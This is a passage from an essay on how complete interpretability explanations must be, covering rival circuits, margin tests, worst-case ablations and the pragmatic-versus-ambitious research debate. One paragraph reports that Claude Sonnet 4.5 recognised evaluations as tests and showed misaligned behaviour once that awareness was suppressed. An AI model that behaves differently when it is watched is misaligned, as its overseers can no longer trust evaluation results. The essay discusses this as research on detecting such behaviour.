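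A different objection is that science aims at more than accurate prediction. Newton's case for universal gravitation, for example, rested on several phenomena that gave agreeing measurements of the same quantity. The equivalent in interpretability would be several kinds of intervention giving the same estimate of what an attention head does. An explanation can score well on prediction without such agreement.

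Even if the aim is prediction, Forster and Sober's argument justifies only AIC's penalty, which is much too weak to keep an explanation of a neural network small. Statisticians also have other aims, and Yang's result implies that no single criterion can achieve all of them.

### What the network determines

ARC's stopping rule may also be a counterexample to the premise that nothing in the network fixes a stopping point. The rule depends on how many bits of optimisation went into producing the network, which is a fact about the network's history that no researcher chooses.

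If someone could measure the amount of optimisation for a large network, the premise would be false, at least on a broad reading of "in the network". On a narrow reading it might still be true, because two networks with identical weights could have different histories. So far, ARC has only been able to judge this amount roughly, and only for a tiny model.

Once someone has chosen a measure of error, the network determines how much error an explanation has. But how much error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations value-laden. A crude intervention may need less detail than a guarantee about the network's performance.

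A choice that depends on a purpose need not be arbitrary. How strong a bridge should be depends on the expected traffic, not on anything in its steel beams, and an engineer who ignores that traffic is making a mistake. Similarly, a stated purpose can make one tolerance right and another wrong.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding the best explanation becomes "an objective inference problem" once researchers have fixed the questions, the class of admissible explanations and the measure of error. But the class of explanations implicitly sets the limit on size. If it includes only circuits with at most 50 heads, for example, researchers have to justify the number 50. They could also define the task so that their favourite explanation comes out best. The paper offers no way to prevent this, but asks researchers to report the definition so that readers can see it.

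The third premise therefore stands for now. Researchers do choose how much to leave unexplained, but the sceptic is right to call that choice arbitrary only if the researchers have no purpose that would justify it.

### Explanations that every penalty rejects

Some comparisons do not depend on the penalty. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good in both size and misfit and better in at least one. The earlier explanation A has 10 parts and leaves 40% of the effect unexplained. Suppose another explanation, D, has 25 parts and leaves 45% unexplained. A is smaller and explains more, so D loses to A under any penalty. D also never wins under a tolerance, because A meets every tolerance that D meets and has fewer parts.

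Among the other three, the exact penalty matters to the choice between A and C only if a researcher's penalty is close to 1.75 percentage points per part. Someone who would add a part whenever it explains at least one more percentage point can choose C without working out their penalty exactly.

Dominance still depends on how researchers measure size and misfit. In the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer transcoder had better scores than the per-layer one with the same number of features, so it dominates if we count features. But its features can write to several layers. If they are spread evenly over the model, each writes to 9.5 layers on average, while a feature in the per-layer transcoder writes to one. The cross-layer transcoder then has about five times as many weights, including those in the encoder, so neither transcoder dominates if we count weights.

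When an explanation is worse on every measure that anyone considers reasonable, researchers can reject it without settling any of the three premises.

### Ties that no penalty breaks

Other comparisons remain undecided whichever penalty is used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A system has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every part outside it to 0.

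The circuits {A} and {B} each reproduce the output perfectly with a single part. The circuit {A, B} also reproduces it perfectly, but it is larger, so any penalty on size rules it out. No penalty can distinguish {A} from {B}, because exchanging A and B leaves the system unchanged, and any rule that treats the two alike gives both circuits the same score. A researcher could choose alphabetically, but that would be arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

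More tests can break the tie. Suppose X is 0 and the researcher forces B to be 1. The real system outputs 1, but the circuit {A} outputs 0 because it leaves B out. If X is 1 and the researcher forces A to be 0, the system still outputs 1 through B, while {A} again outputs 0. By symmetry, {B} also fails two such tests. Only {A, B} matches the system on every test.

A large enough penalty restores the tie. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that X is 1 with probability 1/2, and that five questions count equally: what the system outputs normally, and what it outputs when someone forces A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1.

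| Circuit | Parts | Error without interventions | Error over all five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| {A} | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| {B} | 1 | 0% | 20% |
| {A, B} | 2 | 0% | 0% |

If the penalty is below 20 percentage points per part, {A, B} has the lowest total. Between 20 and 50, {A} and {B} tie for the lowest, and above 50 the empty circuit has the lowest. So interventions show that both parts matter, but a researcher who insists on a small enough explanation must still leave one out, with no reason to prefer either.

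### How many rivals remain

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the field's usual tests in networks small enough to search extensively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. The first started from the network. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR without errors. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

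They took two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and searched the network for neurons that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps. A match counted as perfect if intervening on a step of the algorithm always had the same effect as intervening on the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

The numbers rose quickly in larger networks. The table gives the median number of explanations when networks learned a single logic gate.

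| Search method | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

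Many of the 85 circuits may be easy to exclude, because any penalty on size rejects a circuit if a smaller one also makes no errors. But Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. The counts are also too low, because the search that started from circuits skipped the densest ones and any gates spread over several neurons.

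It is unclear what the counts would be for a language model. A large network has more room for redundant pathways, but it also performs many tasks, which may leave less of it unused. Stricter tests could exclude more rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify every part it leaves out.

The mapping between an explanation and the network needs limits as well. According to Gauderis and colleagues, earlier work found that without the assumption of linear representations, one can map any algorithm onto any network. A researcher who measures the size of the algorithm but not the size of the mapping could then make almost any explanation fit.

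*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that remain equally good instead of picking one. For the system with two copies of X, a researcher can do this in one sentence by saying that either A or B is enough to produce the output. A full list of 45,500 readings would be useless, but the researcher can still report how many there are and which parts they share.

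## How much may stay unexplained for a given purpose

Researchers can justify leaving something unexplained only if their purpose is specific. "Understanding the network" is too vague, but with a claim such as "this circuit produces this behaviour", they can ask whether each omission could make the claim false. The same explanation can therefore be complete enough for one claim but not for another.

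### Four claims about a network

To test whether a certain feature contributes to a certain output, a researcher can remove the feature and leave the rest of the network running, including the unexplained parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the prompt "The princess lost her crown", using one of the subcomponents that VPD found. When they removed it, the model's top prediction after "lost" changed from "her" to "his". The subcomponent therefore contributes to "her" on this prompt, even if nobody can explain any of the others. The main risk in leaving parts unexplained here is that one of them is a backup, which could hide the feature's contribution by taking over when the feature is removed.

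The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour on certain inputs requires a more complete explanation, because the explanation must cover everything that affects the behaviour on those inputs. For the prompt "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents together cut this to 0.046, and the model switched to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. The two subcomponents evidently help to select the type of bracket, while other parts determine that a bracket needs closing. Explaining only these two would support the claim that they contribute to the behaviour, but not that they produce it. Parts that affect the behaviour only on other inputs can stay unexplained.

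If the claim is that a model will never do X, any unexplained part could matter, including features that stayed inactive on every input tested. A commenter on Leo Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) points out that even a perfect answer to one question requires an argument that no hidden structure in the model invalidates it. Researchers have proved such guarantees only for tiny networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview on the race to read AI minds that there is no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees.

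Someone who claims that editing a part will change only Y can leave much of the network unexplained, because the edit leaves the other parts unchanged. The claim depends on what else the edited part does and how later parts react to its new output. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", making a surprised face. They then measured how much the model's other predictions changed, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text where the subcomponent plays no part.

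Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the model to do the same thing with LoRA, a standard method that adds a small correction to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens but not on other text. Checking only the surrounding tokens would therefore have led a researcher to pick the wrong method for keeping the rest of the model unchanged. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures, so editing a part whose function was known was not the best way to limit side effects. Emoticons were also an easy case, which the researchers chose because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents for that task alone.

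### The margin test

All four claims allow the same kind of test: vary the unexplained parts and see whether the conclusion still stands.

Suppose a network has to choose between "Mary" and "John", and the explained parts favour "Mary" by 4 units of score. If the unexplained parts can shift this difference by at most 1.5 in either direction, it stays between 2.5 and 5.5, and the network always chooses "Mary". If they can shift it by 5, it could fall to −1, so the explained parts alone no longer show whether the network prefers "Mary".

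The stronger the claim, the less an explanation may leave unexplained. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, a 95% probability for "Mary" requires a logit difference of 2.94.

| Largest shift from unexplained parts | Possible difference | "The network prefers Mary" | "Mary gets at least 95%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | holds | holds |
| 1.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 | holds | not established |
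| 5.0 | −1.0 to 9.0 | not established | not established |

The number of unexplained parts doesn't enter into the test, because a single part might be able to shift the difference by 5.

The example assumes that unexplained parts simply add to the score. In a real network they can also change what the explained parts do, so researchers have to measure the shift at the output with the whole network running. A completeness score cannot replace this measurement. Knowing that 20% of the influence on an output comes from error nodes is not enough to tell whether that influence could reverse the answer.

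### Averages, random draws and worst cases

The result of the test depends on how a researcher varies the unexplained parts. The mildest way is to replace each part's activation with its average over many inputs. If the conclusion still holds, it did not depend on the parts' exact values. But the average depends on the inputs. Averaging over sentences that all end with a name can preserve the information that a name comes next, while averaging over general text largely removes it. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, reports using general text for this reason, as a slightly stricter test of a circuit. An average can also hide large effects, since a part that raises the score by 5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 5 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

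Random resampling gives the unexplained parts many different values, for example by copying their activations from randomly chosen inputs. The results can support claims about what usually happens. If 1,000 independent draws never overturn the conclusion, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such draws would. But this gives little evidence about rare combinations, such as one in which many small shifts that usually cancel all go in the same direction.

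Researchers can use an optimiser to find such combinations, as VPD does. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried random draws on their two explanations of the "princess" prompt, so all three approaches can be compared, except that they switched the omitted subcomponents off instead of averaging them. The table shows the probability of "her", which is 0.586 in the full model.

| Subcomponents in the explanation | Others at a fixed setting | Others at random strengths | Most damaging setting found |
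|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The explanation with six subcomponents looks excellent when tested with random draws, even better than when everything else is switched off. But it fails completely in the worst case, because the six subcomponents cannot suppress other pathways that would predict different words. An explanation with 14 subcomponents, chosen using random draws, also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues expect much of the published work on circuits to have the same weakness, because researchers have usually tested circuits without searching for damaging ablations.

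A longer search may find a worse case, and only a proof can rule one out. Bushnaq and colleagues also attacked their decomposition of the whole model, using one setting for all 128 texts in a batch. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A researcher who stopped at 20 steps would have considered the decomposition fairly robust, so anyone who reports a worst case should also report the length of the search.

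The strictest possible test would reject some good explanations. Inactive parts of a network add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out. An optimiser that can adjust every part separately for each input could switch off only the parts whose noise points one way, and the remaining noise would add up and change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same setting for many texts. They suggest requiring robustness to ablations that someone might realistically perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

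The optimiser may find a combination of settings for the unexplained parts that no input ever produces, so failing a worst-case test does not refute a claim about ordinary inputs. Random resampling on relevant inputs may be enough to test the claim that a circuit usually produces a behaviour. To test the claim that an edit changes only Y, researchers would have to search over the text on which the edited model will run. To test the claim that a model never does X, they would have to search over inputs as well as settings of the unexplained parts, because the claim covers even the worst input.

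### Rare inputs and costly mistakes

An explanation can have high average completeness and still fail on rare inputs, because they hardly affect the average. Suppose an explanation accounts for 95% of a behaviour on most inputs but none of it on one input in 10,000. Its average completeness is then 94.99%. A researcher who tests randomly chosen inputs would need about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these rare inputs. A model that answers a million requests a day would receive about a hundred of them daily.

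Such gaps are most likely where inputs are unusual, as with the disguised request for malware whose graph consisted largely of error nodes. Deliberately collecting unusual inputs is a more efficient way to find them than taking more random samples of ordinary text. It also helps to report completeness for each group of inputs, including the group where it is lowest.

How small the gap must be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that acting on a true claim brings a benefit B and acting on a false one costs C. Acting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the claim is false is below

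B / (B + C)

If the harm from a mistake is 99 times the benefit, the limit on the chance of a reversal is 1%. To turn this into a limit on the explanation, we again assume that the explained parts favour an answer by 4 units and that the shift from the unexplained parts follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The last column gives the largest standard deviation that keeps the chance of a reversal below the limit.

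| Cost of a mistake relative to the benefit | Highest acceptable chance of a mistake | Largest standard deviation of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | 2.4 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.7 |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | 1.1 |

Moving from the second row to the third makes the limit on mistakes a hundred times stricter, but requires cutting the unexplained variance by only about 60%. This result depends on the Gaussian assumption. If a hidden pathway adds a shift of 10 on one input in 1,000, the standard deviation hardly changes, but the chance of a reversal cannot fall to 0.01%. When mistakes would be very harmful, researchers therefore need evidence about the largest shifts as well as a smaller average residual.

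Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. If two methods each miss 5% of failures independently, together they miss 0.25%. The benefit is much smaller if both fail on the same unusual inputs.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have openly disagreed about whether to aim for full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly. Much of the team's earlier work had tried to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. Looking back, they ask how low that error needed to be and how reducing it would help them learn what the method can do.

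The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in these tests, but it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. The researchers could show that the original result was misleading without explaining the rest of the model. The 8% figure is less certain than that conclusion, because the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

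A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved. A claim about one past incident covers a limited set of inputs, so a partial explanation may be enough. The team also wants to monitor models for problems that don't appear in their written reasoning. Gaps in the explanation matter much more for monitoring, because a monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

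Gao defends the ambitious goal because a detailed explanation can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for example about whether a model is scheming. Gao also argues that such an explanation is more likely to remain useful when future models differ from current ones. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that researchers can explain some behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels by training new models with sparse connections. The 2022 circuit for completing sentences with the right name, a behaviour of similar complexity, has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. The comparison is imperfect because the new models were built to be easy to interpret.

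Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no fully precise definition and that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. ARC, which also has ambitious aims, thinks researchers who share them have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pragmatic research has its own risk, because if interpretability methods must compete with simpler ones on practical measures, researchers will keep those that score well, whether or not they produce understanding.

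Part of this disagreement is about which claims people need. Partial explanations can already show that a feature contributes to a known failure, and waiting for a full explanation would be a mistake for that purpose. Neither side has a method that can show a large model will never do something. If safety depends on such claims, people who take the pragmatic approach still need something close to full understanding, or another kind of guarantee.

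### What a report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between claim and measurement as a separate kind of failure. For example, a researcher may show that a simple classifier can detect a concept from a network's activations, then claim that the network computes that concept. More data would make the measurement more precise, but the measurement still wouldn't support the claim. Readers can notice the mismatch if the report states both the claim and what was measured.

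The table gives an example of what a report could state, with invented entries for a circuit that selects the right name.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | These 20 attention heads are enough to make the network prefer the right name |
| Inputs | 10,000 English sentences with two names, all from one template |
| Error measure | Difference in score between the two names |
| Residual | The circuit gives a difference of 4.0. The other heads shifted it by at most 1.5 in 10,000 random draws and by 3.1 in a search of 300 steps |
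| Completeness at different sizes | 60% with 10 heads, 88% with 20, 93% with 40 |
| Tolerance and reason | A shift of less than 4.0, because a larger one could reverse the preference |
| Rivals | Two other circuits of 20 heads do equally well, and all three share 14 heads |

Most of these items come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which recommends reporting the definition of the task, any remaining rival explanations, the residual risk, comparisons with randomised networks, and the uncertainty of the result, including the effect of choices such as the dataset and random seed. The different ways of varying the omitted parts come from Bushnaq and colleagues. Their proposed decomposition, which has an adjustable level of detail, would also provide the figures for completeness at different sizes. This report adds the stated reason for the tolerance, an item that follows from the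 margin test.

These figures let readers with other purposes reach their own conclusions. For someone who needs a difference of at least 2, the example circuit passed the random draws, where the difference stayed above 2.5, but failed the search, which reduced it to 0.9. Someone interested in sentences from other templates can see that the report contains no evidence about them.

The extra work is often modest. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored, and some comparisons with randomised networks take a single run or less. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. It also warns against trying to eliminate rival explanations by asking fewer questions. Dropping a question cannot rule out any explanation that answers every question correctly, and it may add others that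 had failed only on that question.
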